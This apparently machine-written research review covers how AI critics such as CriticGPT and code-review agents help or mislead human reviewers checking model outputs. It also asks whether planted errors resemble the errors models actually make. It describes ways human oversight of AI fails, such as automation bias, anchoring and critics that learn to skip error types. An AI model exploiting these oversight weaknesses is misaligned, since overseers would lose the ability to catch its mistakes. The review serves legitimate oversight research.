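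There are three possible explanations for why a rater marked down an answer that CriticGPT had flagged. The critique may have shown the rater a real problem that was hard to see. CriticGPT may have flagged worse answers, which a second rater would often have marked down without reading the critique. Or the rater may have believed a false criticism.

A third group of raters could separate the first two explanations by checking the same flagged answers without critiques. If they lowered the ratings of 15%, the choice of answers would account for half of the gap between 6% and 24%. Ruling out false criticisms would require an independent check of the alleged problems, or planted errors with known descriptions. The recheck is therefore good evidence that a critic can direct people to answers worth rereading, but it doesn't measure how much a critique improves their ability to find errors.

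McAleese and colleagues found that they could improve this screening by starting with the answers whose critiques their reward model scored highest. These critiques were more likely to identify a real problem and less likely to report a false one. The 6% figure means that about one in 17 supposedly flawless answers looked seriously flawed to the next person who read it.

### Newer comparisons

AI critics have improved a lot since 2024, but few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure how many planted errors people catch with and without an AI critic. Many newer studies test AI systems alone, as Litvak did, or compare them with people working without help. For example, Shen, Wu and colleagues planted errors such as a swapped left and right in Chinese hospital reports for *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026). The model DeepSeek-R1 found 84% of 64 errors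 after seeing a few examples. Two groups of trainee radiologists found 52% and 53%, and more experienced radiologists found between 69% and 94%.

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 had a similar lead on naturally occurring errors. It found and correctly classified 96% of them, compared with 45–67% for three radiologists.

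These comparisons show that a critic could help people a lot, but not whether they would use its help well. They would also have to reject its false alarms. When Shen and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 800 ordinary reports, it identified 117 real errors, but these were only 56.5% of its alarms. The other 90 or so were false.

The closest recent tests of this combination come from pharmacists. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists checked 213 real prescriptions. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked alone and the other saw warnings from a small version of Qwen3, with the relevant passages from the drug's package insert. A panel of senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions faulty, and none of the errors were planted.

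| | Faulty prescriptions caught (of 62) | Sound prescriptions flagged (of 151) |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 (55%) | 9 (6%) |
| AI alone | 62 (100%) | 15 (10%) |
| Pharmacist with AI | 61 (98%) | 5 (3%) |

AI help raised the pharmacists' catch rate without raising their false-alarm rate, so they did not simply become more willing to object. Their sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well they told errors from correct prescriptions, rose from about 1.7 to 4.0. Their average time per prescription fell from 2.3 minutes to 1.1. Like OpenAI's programmers, the pharmacists mainly filtered out the AI's false alarms. With its help, they raised a third as many false alarms as the AI alone and caught only one fewer error.

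The size of the improvement probably depends heavily on the task. In 51 of the 62 faulty prescriptions, the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis. A model given the package insert can check for this fairly mechanically, and a pharmacist can confirm the warning by reading the quoted passage. A subtle bug in a program is harder to find and to confirm. The study also included only two pharmacists, each with one or two years of experience, and more experienced reviewers might have gained less.

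Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, came closer to repeating the original experiment because they wrote the errors themselves. Their 40 fictional patient cases contained 91 errors, such as harmful combinations of drugs, and the typical case had 13 medication orders. Six pharmacists reviewed cases with and without help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. They caught 61% of the errors with help and 46% without it. The share of their reports that were correct rose from 52% without help to 57% with it.

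This improvement is similar to the one in the 2022 study, but much less certain. The differences between the pharmacists alone, the AI alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). If all three were equally good, differences at least this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The study had so few pharmacists that it could easily have missed a real benefit.

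The three experiments that report catch rates for people with and without help are set side by side here:

| Study | Errors | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Planted | 27% | Not a condition | 45% |
| Ong and colleagues | Planted | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Liu and colleagues | Natural | 55% | 100% | 98% |

If the AI already catches every error, a person can improve the results only by removing false alarms. In two experiments without planted errors, *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that it is hard for a person working with a highly accurate model to outperform the model alone.

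The pharmacists in the study by Ong and colleagues could add more, because Claude missed about half of the errors. If the pharmacists had missed errors independently of Claude and accepted all of its correct warnings, together they would have caught about 74%. Together they caught 61%, so the pharmacists either tended to miss the same errors as Claude or rejected some of its correct warnings.

The benefit also varied with the kind of error. With Claude's help, the pharmacists caught 66% of errors that could cause serious harm, about one and a half times their unassisted rate. Claude alone caught 52%. But the pharmacists caught fewer unsuitable doses with Claude's help (43%) than without it (52%).

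## When does AI help fail or mislead reviewers?

AI help raised catch rates on summaries and prescriptions, but it doesn't always do so. If reviewers look only where an AI critic points, they can miss flaws they would have found by themselves. If the critic is wrong, they may believe it and do worse than they would have alone.

### Developers who started from ChatGPT's review

Tufano and colleagues tested the first problem in 2024, using the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. They planted 48 flaws in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 professional developers. Developers started a third of the reviews from scratch, a third from a review written by ChatGPT, and a third from a review that listed every planted flaw. The researchers wrote this complete review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was automatically generated. Developers could keep, change or delete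 the comments they received, and add their own.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the review supplied (mean) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted problems the developer reported (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All problems reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, taken from the review supplied (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
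| Different lines commented on, across 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |

ChatGPT's reviews made the developers' reports longer without helping them find more of the planted problems. On average, developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, but many of these were minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the other problems that unassisted developers found averaged 1.8, and the other problems ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only modestly, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little. In one case, ChatGPT suggested adding comments to code that was already easy to follow. It also missed a planted bug that made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 when converting numbers to hexadecimal.

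The help did not save time either. The differences in the table were not statistically significant, but both assisted groups took longer on average, probably because they had to read each comment and check it against the code.

The complete review worked much better, but as with OpenAI's pre-filled forms, a developer who left the review unchanged would have done just as well. The result shows that developers accept correct comments, but not whether they would have rejected false ones.

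### Help that replaces a reviewer's own findings

Suppose a program contains 100 planted errors. A critic finds 42 of them, and a reviewer working alone finds 50. If the reviewer is equally good at finding the errors the critic missed, the reviewer should find half of those 58, or 29, for a combined total of 71. In the experiment, reviewers working with the critic caught about 50. If they kept all 42 of the critic's catches, they found only about eight of the other 58, or 14% instead of 50%.

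This may be because reviewers stopped searching the parts of the program that the critic didn't flag, or because people and the critic find the same errors easy to catch. In the extreme version of the second case, the 50 errors a reviewer catches alone would include all 42 that the critic catches, so the critic would add nothing even if the reviewer searched just as hard as before.

The lines that developers commented on help separate these explanations, which the catch rates can't do. If assisted developers had searched as usual and then added ChatGPT's comments, they should have covered at least as many different lines as the unassisted group. Instead, the assisted group covered 371 lines and the unassisted group covered 484. The average assisted review covered about as many lines as an unassisted one, but the assisted reviews were more alike. For one Java program, three unassisted developers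 reported eight problems, each on lines that only one of the three mentioned. Three developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported only three such problems.

Line counts are a rough measure, since one comment can cover a whole function, but they suggest that reviewers searched less widely. This matters especially when several people review the same work, because a second reviewer is useful mainly for finding what the first one missed, and will find less of it if both start from the same critique.

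The experiment was also small. Judging from Tufano and colleagues' regression, developers who find 50% of planted problems alone could have a true rate of about 33% to 66% with ChatGPT's review. A rise to 71% therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller gain or a loss is quite possible. A larger study could separate the two explanations by reporting how often unassisted reviewers find the errors that the critic missed.

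### Errors planted in the advice

Researchers can plant errors in the AI's advice instead of in the work under review, then measure how often people reject the bad advice. Dong and colleagues did this by altering an AI judge's scores for teaching videos, but most such experiments come from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical references. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how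 to evaluate its output critically.

The physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases had flawed advice, so the loss on those cases would have been about 28 points if the two groups did equally well on the rest. Some physicians also never looked at the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

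The researchers concluded that the flawed advice caused automation bias, but the trial had no group working without AI. A physician who ignored a bad recommendation would still have lost the benefit of a good one, which could explain part of the difference. The trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but doesn't measure how much worse it is than no advice. It also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant took it.

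Other studies suggest that bad advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while incorrect advice made them much less likely than having no AI at all.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against misleading AI help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

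| Radiologists | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists looked almost equally skilled when the AI's suggestions were correct, so only the wrong suggestions showed how much the less experienced radiologists were relying on the system. Even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. However, the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and people who had used a system for months and knew its weaknesses might be more careful.

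Inexperienced people may also gain the most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* gave people time to check the advice, which might be expected to prevent these mistakes. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about surgery, law and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer and an explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy on the questions was 75%.

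After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart, but it should have lowered their confidence in the wrong answers. They answered 73–74% of the questions correctly, about the same as the model alone.

The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A long explanation can contain many true statements and one false one that decides the answer. Verifying the true statements may have made participants more confident in the conclusion, even though those statements had no bearing on the mistake. Alternatively, the questions may have been hard to research, and the sources participants found may have misled them as much as the model. The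 experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations.

A comparison group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. But two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer seems to have pulled people towards its accuracy, helping the weakest and holding back the strongest. Ten people are too few to be sure, but the developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues also became more alike when they started from the same review.

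### Showing the help later

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the work first and see the AI's comments only afterwards. This wouldn't save time, but reviewers should still find what they would have found on their own. The team did not test this order, so the evidence for it comes from elsewhere.

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before making their own judgement. In the study by Dong and colleagues, experts made their own judgements before seeing the AI's scores and seldom moved towards a planted error, but there was no comparison group that saw the scores first.

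A randomised trial found no overall advantage to having either the physician or the AI go first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4. Some saw its analysis before giving their own, while others saw it afterwards and could revise their answers. In both groups, the system also compared the two analyses and commented on their differences. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

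These results are consistent because the best order depends on how often the AI is right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 87% and physicians without it scored 75%, so deferring to it usually helped. Suppose reviewers who see the AI's answer first are right 90% of the time when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong, while reviewers who judge first are right 85% and 60% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer first then gives better results only if the AI is right on more than about 86% of cases. Even above that level, reviewers who see the answer first will catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is what matters if their job is to oversee the AI.

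The trial also exposed a weakness in asking the AI for a second opinion. The AI's list included all three of the physician's suggested diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it received them before giving its own, but in only 3% when it went first. The researchers think the AI was anchoring on the physician's answer. It would be better to have the AI analyse the case without the physician's answer, but hide its analysis until the physician has finished.

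### Other remedies

Some evidence supports showing people the case for both sides. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5, which was wrong on one of the four. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Those participants were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but their overall improvement was not significant. They also trusted the model less, which made their probability estimates worse overall because the model was usually right.

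More guidance doesn't necessarily help. In the second experiment, half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They did no better than the others, and in the first of two rounds they did slightly worse. Experts judged only about 40% of these questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have worked. In the second round, the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer, but participants still became more confident in wrong answers after their research.

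A simpler idea is to show only the critic's most important comments. This loses few catches if the critic ranks its comments well. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review code changes and list their findings in order of severity. When an agent found the known bug, it ranked the bug among its first three findings 89% of the time. A short list would therefore save a reviewer a lot of reading, but it could hide an error that the critic underrated. It also wouldn't necessarily make people search the rest of the work more carefully, and they might even take it as a sign that the rest was fine.

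Confidence cues are meant to help people decide which comments to trust. Every assisted reviewer in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues saw the critic's scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores helped. In Mahmud's test, Gemma 4 almost always reported full confidence, and a cue like that could do more harm than good. Yang and colleagues consider training agents to judge and communicate their own uncertainty a promising research direction.

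According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explaining an AI's recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust wrong recommendations more.

### When the critic can't find the error either

If the critic misses an error that the reviewer can't find alone, presenting the critic's comments differently won't help. McAleese and colleagues ran into this problem with hard, competition-style programming tasks. For each task, they collected one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors saw both and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. They did slightly better when they also saw an AI critique of each solution, but the difference was not significant.

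The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power compared with the process that produced the solutions. ChatGPT could seldom solve these problems, so they sampled many attempts to find a correct solution, but the critic got only one attempt at each critique. If a model needs a hundred tries to solve a problem, a similar model may well fail to identify the flaw in a wrong solution in one try.

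They did not test this by giving the critic much more computing power, and they used an early critic without the search method that later made critiques more thorough. Yang and colleagues provide some indirect support. When they raised the effort setting of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, from low to maximum, the share of bugs it found rose from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. More computation can make a critic much better, though these bugs came from ordinary software projects rather than competition problems.

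### Code-review agents in 2026

The critics of 2024 read a short program and wrote comments, while newer review agents can search a whole project and run its code. Yang and colleagues tested ten models in this role on 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each contained a natural error that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the changes became part of the project, and the rest got through and were fixed later.

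In real projects, the best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named 71.9% of the bugs in its first five findings. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, named 47.7%. The best agent is a far stronger critic than ChatGPT was in 2024, when ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42% of the problems planted in programs of at most a few hundred lines.

The tendency to find mostly minor problems also seems to have weakened. The odds of an agent catching a severe bug were nearly twice those for a less severe one, after adjusting for other features of the change. Human reviewers were relatively worse at catching severe bugs and better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain. But the benchmark records only whether an agent finds the known bug, not how many of its other findings were trivial or false, and Opus 5 typically reported about six per change.

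Agents still have trouble catching bugs when the evidence lies outside the changed lines. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in those lines. On 800 changes from a company's private projects, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines, agents' results dropped by up to 25.5%.

AI reviewers usually find the right file but often fail to identify the bug in it. The strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of their reviews but correctly described the bug in only 56.2%. Opus 5 commented on the right file 92% of the time and identified the bug 75% of the time. When an agent points to the right file for the wrong reason, it could lead a careful person to the real bug or convincingly distract them from it.

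The material that agents review can also mislead them, much as an AI's advice can mislead people. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a comment in the code and the author's description both said what the code was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model accepted it. A person who read the same description could easily make the same mistake.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. People caught half of the bugs in their original reviews, and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half. The calculation assumes that people would still find everything they found before, which Tufano and colleagues give reason to doubt. If reviewers accepted all of the agent's first five findings and looked no further, they would catch 71.9%.

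## Do planted errors resemble the errors models make?

A planted error can resemble a natural one in some ways and differ in others. Researchers can compare four properties separately:

- the kind of mistake, such as a wrong comparison or a misread requirement
- its severity
- how difficult it is to catch
- how it fits into the surrounding work

The last property is the easiest to overlook. A model that writes the faulty check, which accepts any file path starting with the characters `/safedir`, will probably also write a comment defending it and tests with paths like `/etc/passwd`, which the check handles correctly. If a contractor plants the same check in a sound program, the old comment may still mention comparing whole folder names, and the old tests may include a path into `/safedir_old`, which the check wrongly accepts. The faulty line is identical in both programs, but in the planted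 version the surrounding comment and tests may reveal the error.

### When planted bugs were harder to catch

The planted bugs in the study by McAleese and colleagues were more severe and harder to catch than the natural errors they used for comparison. However, the researchers selected only natural errors that an earlier rater had already caught, in programs the rater had marked down for a clear and well-described problem.

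This selection can make planted bugs look harder than natural errors even when they aren't. Suppose a model's code contains 100 natural errors, half easy and half hard, and raters catch 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. They find 45 errors, 40 easy and 5 hard. If equally skilled new raters then review only those 45, they will catch about 72% of them, because nearly all are easy. The new raters would catch only 45% of planted bugs with the same mix of difficulty as the original 100.

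The OpenAI comparison therefore shows that planted bugs were harder than the errors people had found, but not whether they were harder than the errors in ChatGPT's code as a whole. Neither set can represent the errors that nobody catches, because contractors can plant only bugs they can think of and raters can report only errors they notice. If neither group knows about a library's odd behaviour, errors involving it will be missing from both sets.

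The two sets also contained different kinds of error, which affected what the critic learned. Before the researchers added their search method, CriticGPT compared more favorably with ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural errors. They report that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The likely reason is that comments about these errors seldom earned the critic a better rating, since contractors seldom planted them.

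This version of CriticGPT could be less comprehensive on the natural errors than the ChatGPT then in use. McAleese and colleagues attribute that to its more cautious critiques and its smaller training budget. A test on planted bugs alone would have hidden these omissions, because the types of error it missed were rare among the planted bugs.

### Natural errors that had already escaped a check

Studies can also select natural errors that are hard to catch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used changes that AI agents had made to Django, a Python web framework. The faulty changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but most failed a stricter set. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed the changes at three effort settings, and could run the code and write their own tests. More effort helped, but even the best combination of model and setting accepted 45% of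 the faulty changes.

By contrast, the AI reviewers Mahmud tested missed only about 4% of the buggy circuit designs, where most of the bugs were also natural errors. The tasks are too different for the way errors were selected to explain the whole gap. But errors that have got past one set of tests are bound to be harder to catch, on the whole, than errors that somebody has already reported.

The Django study also shows that a "natural error" may not be an error. When the researchers checked their 90 labels, they corrected 11. Eight code changes labelled wrong were acceptable, mostly because the stricter tests checked for details that the task had never specified, and three labelled correct were faulty. Of the 55 changes finally classed as wrong, 32 failed tests that may have checked for something the task didn't require, so some of the reviewers' apparent misses may have been reasonable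 decisions. Planted errors have an advantage here because the person who makes one can confirm and document what is wrong.

### When planted bugs were easier to catch

Mahmud made the fairest comparison between planted and natural errors. For 42 of the circuit designs, he had both a natural bug, written by a code-generating model, and a planted bug, made by applying one simple rule to the correct version. The two bugs in each pair shared the same design and correct version, so differences in those could not explain a difference in catch rates.

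Twelve AI reviewers judged all the designs, giving 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. They missed natural bugs 28 times (5.6%) and planted bugs 9 times (1.8%). Ten of the twelve missed more natural bugs than planted ones. Llama 3.3 70B accounted for 9 of the natural misses and 4 of the planted ones, but the gap remains without it, with 19 natural misses and 5 planted. The difference is statistically significant in a test on the individual verdicts, but that test probably overstates the certainty because the 504 verdicts concern only 42 designs, and several models could have missed the same unusual bug.

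Mahmud suggests that planted bugs were easier to catch because each changed a single visible element, such as an operator, while a natural bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. This is plausible, but the rule used to plant the bug also mattered. In the full set of 50 planted bugs, ten swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression, so a circuit that should output A when a signal is on and B when it is off did the reverse. Reviewers missed these 5% of the time, about as often as natural bugs, and the other 40 less than 1% of the time. Ten bugs are too few to say much about this rule, but they show that a simple change isn't always obvious.

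Mahmud removed six supposed bugs that were artefacts of the simulator and would have made the comparison misleading. Three of the six, all caused by timing delays, came from a specially trained code generator. Most reviewers appeared to miss 30–50% of that generator's bugs when those three were included, but nine of the twelve missed none once they were removed.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

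The OpenAI contractors tried to write subtle bugs and tested many of them on a critic, and the researchers compared these bugs with errors that people had already caught. Mahmud used mechanical rules to plant bugs and compared them with errors that a simulator had found, whether or not a reviewer would have noticed them. The two studies chose both their planted and their natural errors differently, which helps explain their opposite results.

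Software engineers found a similar pattern two decades earlier. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, measured how many faults a random set of 100 tests would detect. On a program from the European Space Agency, the tests detected an average of 75% of the mutants (faults generated by rules) and 77% of 38 real faults. On seven smaller programs, they detected 90–99% of the mutants but only 63–93% of the faults people had planted.

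The people who planted those faults by hand had thrown out the ones that many tests detected, and about half as many that were too hard to detect. The comparison is indirect, because no program had both real faults and hand-planted ones. Still, faults that people invented and then filtered were again unusually hard to detect.

| Study | Planted errors | Natural errors | Harder to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
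| McAleese and colleagues | People's edits, many tested on a critic | Already caught by a rater | Planted |
| Andrews and colleagues, seven small programs | People's edits, with many easy ones removed | Real faults in a different program | Planted |
| Andrews and colleagues, space program | Changes made by rule | Corrected during testing and use | About equal |
| Mahmud | Changes made by rule | Found by simulation | Natural |

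### Can mutants stand in for real faults?

The largest early test of this question was *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* by Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014). They collected 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, along with the tests that exposed them, and generated 230,000 mutants. If a test that exposed a real fault also detected mutants that the earlier tests had missed, they called the fault "coupled" to those mutants. A developer who had tried to detect every mutant would probably have written a test that exposed the coupled fault too.

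This was true of 262 of the 357 faults, or 73%. Another 32 would have needed better mutation rules. In one of these, a programmer had called `indexOf` instead of `lastIndexOf`, which found the first dot in a name instead of the last. The researchers could think of no suitable rule for the remaining 63.

Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the code the tests ran. This is good evidence for using mutants to compare test suites.

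The match is much weaker in the other direction, from mutants to real faults. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* examined 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults, using a stricter scale that accounted for how many tests failed and why. About half of the real faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. A large set of mutants can therefore include close equivalents of many real faults even if most of the mutants resemble none of them. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) accepts mutants as a valid substitute in many settings, but warns that they may include too many simple arithmetic and logic bugs and too few mistakes in algorithms or data structures.

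The real faults in such studies are also a selected group. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 apparent bug fixes but could reproduce and isolate the fault in only 357. For machine learning software, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which researchers reproduced 52% of the faults in existing collections.

Even a perfect result in this debate would not settle whether mutants are good planted errors for reviewers, because tests respond only to what a program does, while reviewers read the code itself. Two bugs that make the same tests fail can look different in the code, and one may be much easier to spot.

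### Bug detectors that worked only on synthetic bugs

If planted errors closely resemble natural ones, a model trained to recognise planted errors should also recognise natural ones. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors trained on correct programs with synthetic bugs inserted often scored above 90% on tests built the same way, but fewer than 10% of their alarms were correct on real software projects. The paper attributes this gap to a mismatch between synthetic and real bugs.

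But those two figures measure different things, and the rarity of real bugs could explain part of the gap. If one function in 100 has a bug, and a detector flags 90% of buggy functions and 10% of sound ones, only about 8% of its alarms are correct, even if the real bugs look exactly like the synthetic ones.

The researchers found better evidence for a mismatch when they trained a detector on synthetic bugs and then on real ones, and it performed well on real projects. But training on real bugs could also have made the detector raise fewer alarms, so this result doesn't fully distinguish between the two explanations.

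### Artificial flaws in descriptions of physical scenes

*World Models in Words* (Bourigault, 2026) used the same measure for artificial and natural errors, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. It tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each model had to describe a physical scene, the change it expected and the result. Bourigault made training data by pairing each valid description with a copy containing one artificial flaw, such as a reversed force or two events in the wrong order. Bourigault then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to prefer the valid description in each pair.

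| Errors in the test | How often the trained model preferred the valid description |
|---|---|
| Kinds of artificial flaw used in training | 84% |
| New kinds of artificial flaw | 79% |
| Natural errors by the same model before training | 71% |

Random choices would score 50%, so the model had learned something that applied to natural errors. But its advantage over guessing was more than a quarter smaller on natural errors (21 points) than on new kinds of artificial flaw (29 points). Bourigault explains that artificial flaws can be too clean, while natural errors may extend over several steps or be ambiguous. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because pairs in which neither description is clearly better would lower any judge's score.

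### The right errors in the wrong places

Even matching the kinds of error very closely may not be enough. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach three small models to correct themselves while multiplying four-digit numbers or solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They inserted one to four errors in a fifth of the training solutions. For example, a step adding 9,872 and 86,380 might give 106,252 instead of 96,252. The next line announced a mistake, and the one after it gave the correct step. The models learned to write the announcement and the correction, but not the error.

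The researchers designed the inserted errors by studying the mistakes that similar models made. To check whether the artificial multiplication errors matched natural ones, they took 100 natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 artificial candidates for each error. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared digit for digit among the candidates.

They then gave the trained models unfinished solutions that ended in an error. Some of these errors were inserted, and others were natural errors made by a twin model trained only on correct solutions.

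| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The models didn't always correct the errors they recognised. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the inserted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. The training raised the accuracy of the models' final answers by less than five percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third.

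Wu and colleagues conclude that the models failed on natural errors because those errors depend on context. A likely mechanism is that an inserted error usually falls on a step the model can do correctly, so the wrong number conflicts with the one the model would calculate. A natural error falls on a step the model tends to get wrong, so when the model recalculates, it gets the same wrong number and doesn't detect the error. Consistent with this, when models detected a mistake but failed to correct it, they almost always repeated the original wrong step.

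The multiplication results are the best evidence for this explanation, because multiplication is the only task on which the researchers measured how closely planted errors matched the models' own. The larger drop on Sudoku could be partly due to a poorer match.

The experiment used tiny models on toy problems and tested self-correction rather than review, but it suggests a risk for planted-error studies. A critic closely related to the model that wrote the work may catch planted errors but miss the model's own, because it would make the same mistakes. The same could happen with a human reviewer who shares the model's misunderstanding.

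Planted errors may not resemble the errors models make, even when a language model writes them. In early trials, Wu and colleagues prompted language models to insert errors, but the models often generated text disclosing the mistake, or made one that looked unnatural.

### How to test whether planted errors are realistic

A direct test is to have experts sort planted and natural errors without knowing which are which. Researchers should point out each error in its full context, so that the experts can judge whether it looks natural without having to find it first. They should also let the experts study some labelled natural errors beforehand, since people may have wrong ideas about how models fail. If the experts sort 70 of 100 errors correctly, the planted ones are recognisably different, and the experts' reasons may show what to change. A score of 50 would match guessing, but it would not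 prove that the two kinds are indistinguishable, because with only 100 errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

The classifiers that McAleese and colleagues used to look for traces of editing can't substitute for this, because a bug can show no traces and still be one that ChatGPT would never write.

Researchers can compare the kinds of error more simply by sorting planted and natural errors into the same categories and counting each. Before OpenAI's critic learned to ignore certain types of error, this would have shown that those types were rare among the planted bugs. Raters who don't know whether an error was planted can also score its severity.

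To compare how hard planted errors and models' own errors are to catch, researchers can give both sets to reviewers who had no part in finding or filtering either one, preferably with both kinds of error in the same piece of work, as Mahmud did. If the catch rates differ, the researchers can choose planted errors so that both sets contain similar shares of easy and hard ones. They then need new reviewers for the main study, because an error that a few people happened to miss will look harder than it is, and the original reviewers' results will make the sets seem better matched than they are.

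Researchers should match the sets for difficulty separately for people and AI systems. Equal difficulty still doesn't make two errors interchangeable. One error may be hard because it requires knowledge of an obscure library, and another because it is buried in a long file. A critic could help a reviewer greatly with one and hardly at all with the other.

Rank agreement tests whether planted and natural errors put reviewers in the same order. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation:

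ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of reviewers and d is the difference between a reviewer's ranks on the two sets. The result is 1 if the order is identical, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. (Ties need a slightly different calculation.)

Mahmud's results for the 42 matched designs show that a high rank correlation can easily be misleading. Ranking the twelve reviewers by overall accuracy gives a correlation of about 0.95 between natural and planted bugs. Much of that agreement is built in, because both sets include the same correct designs and most of the reviewers' mistakes were false alarms on those designs. Ranking the reviewers only by how many bugs they missed gives a correlation of about 0.2, which disappears if Llama is left out. The other eleven reviewers each missed at most three natural bugs and one planted bug, too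 few to rank them reliably. A useful test of rank agreement needs errors hard enough to produce many misses, and it should rank catch rates separately from false-alarm rates.

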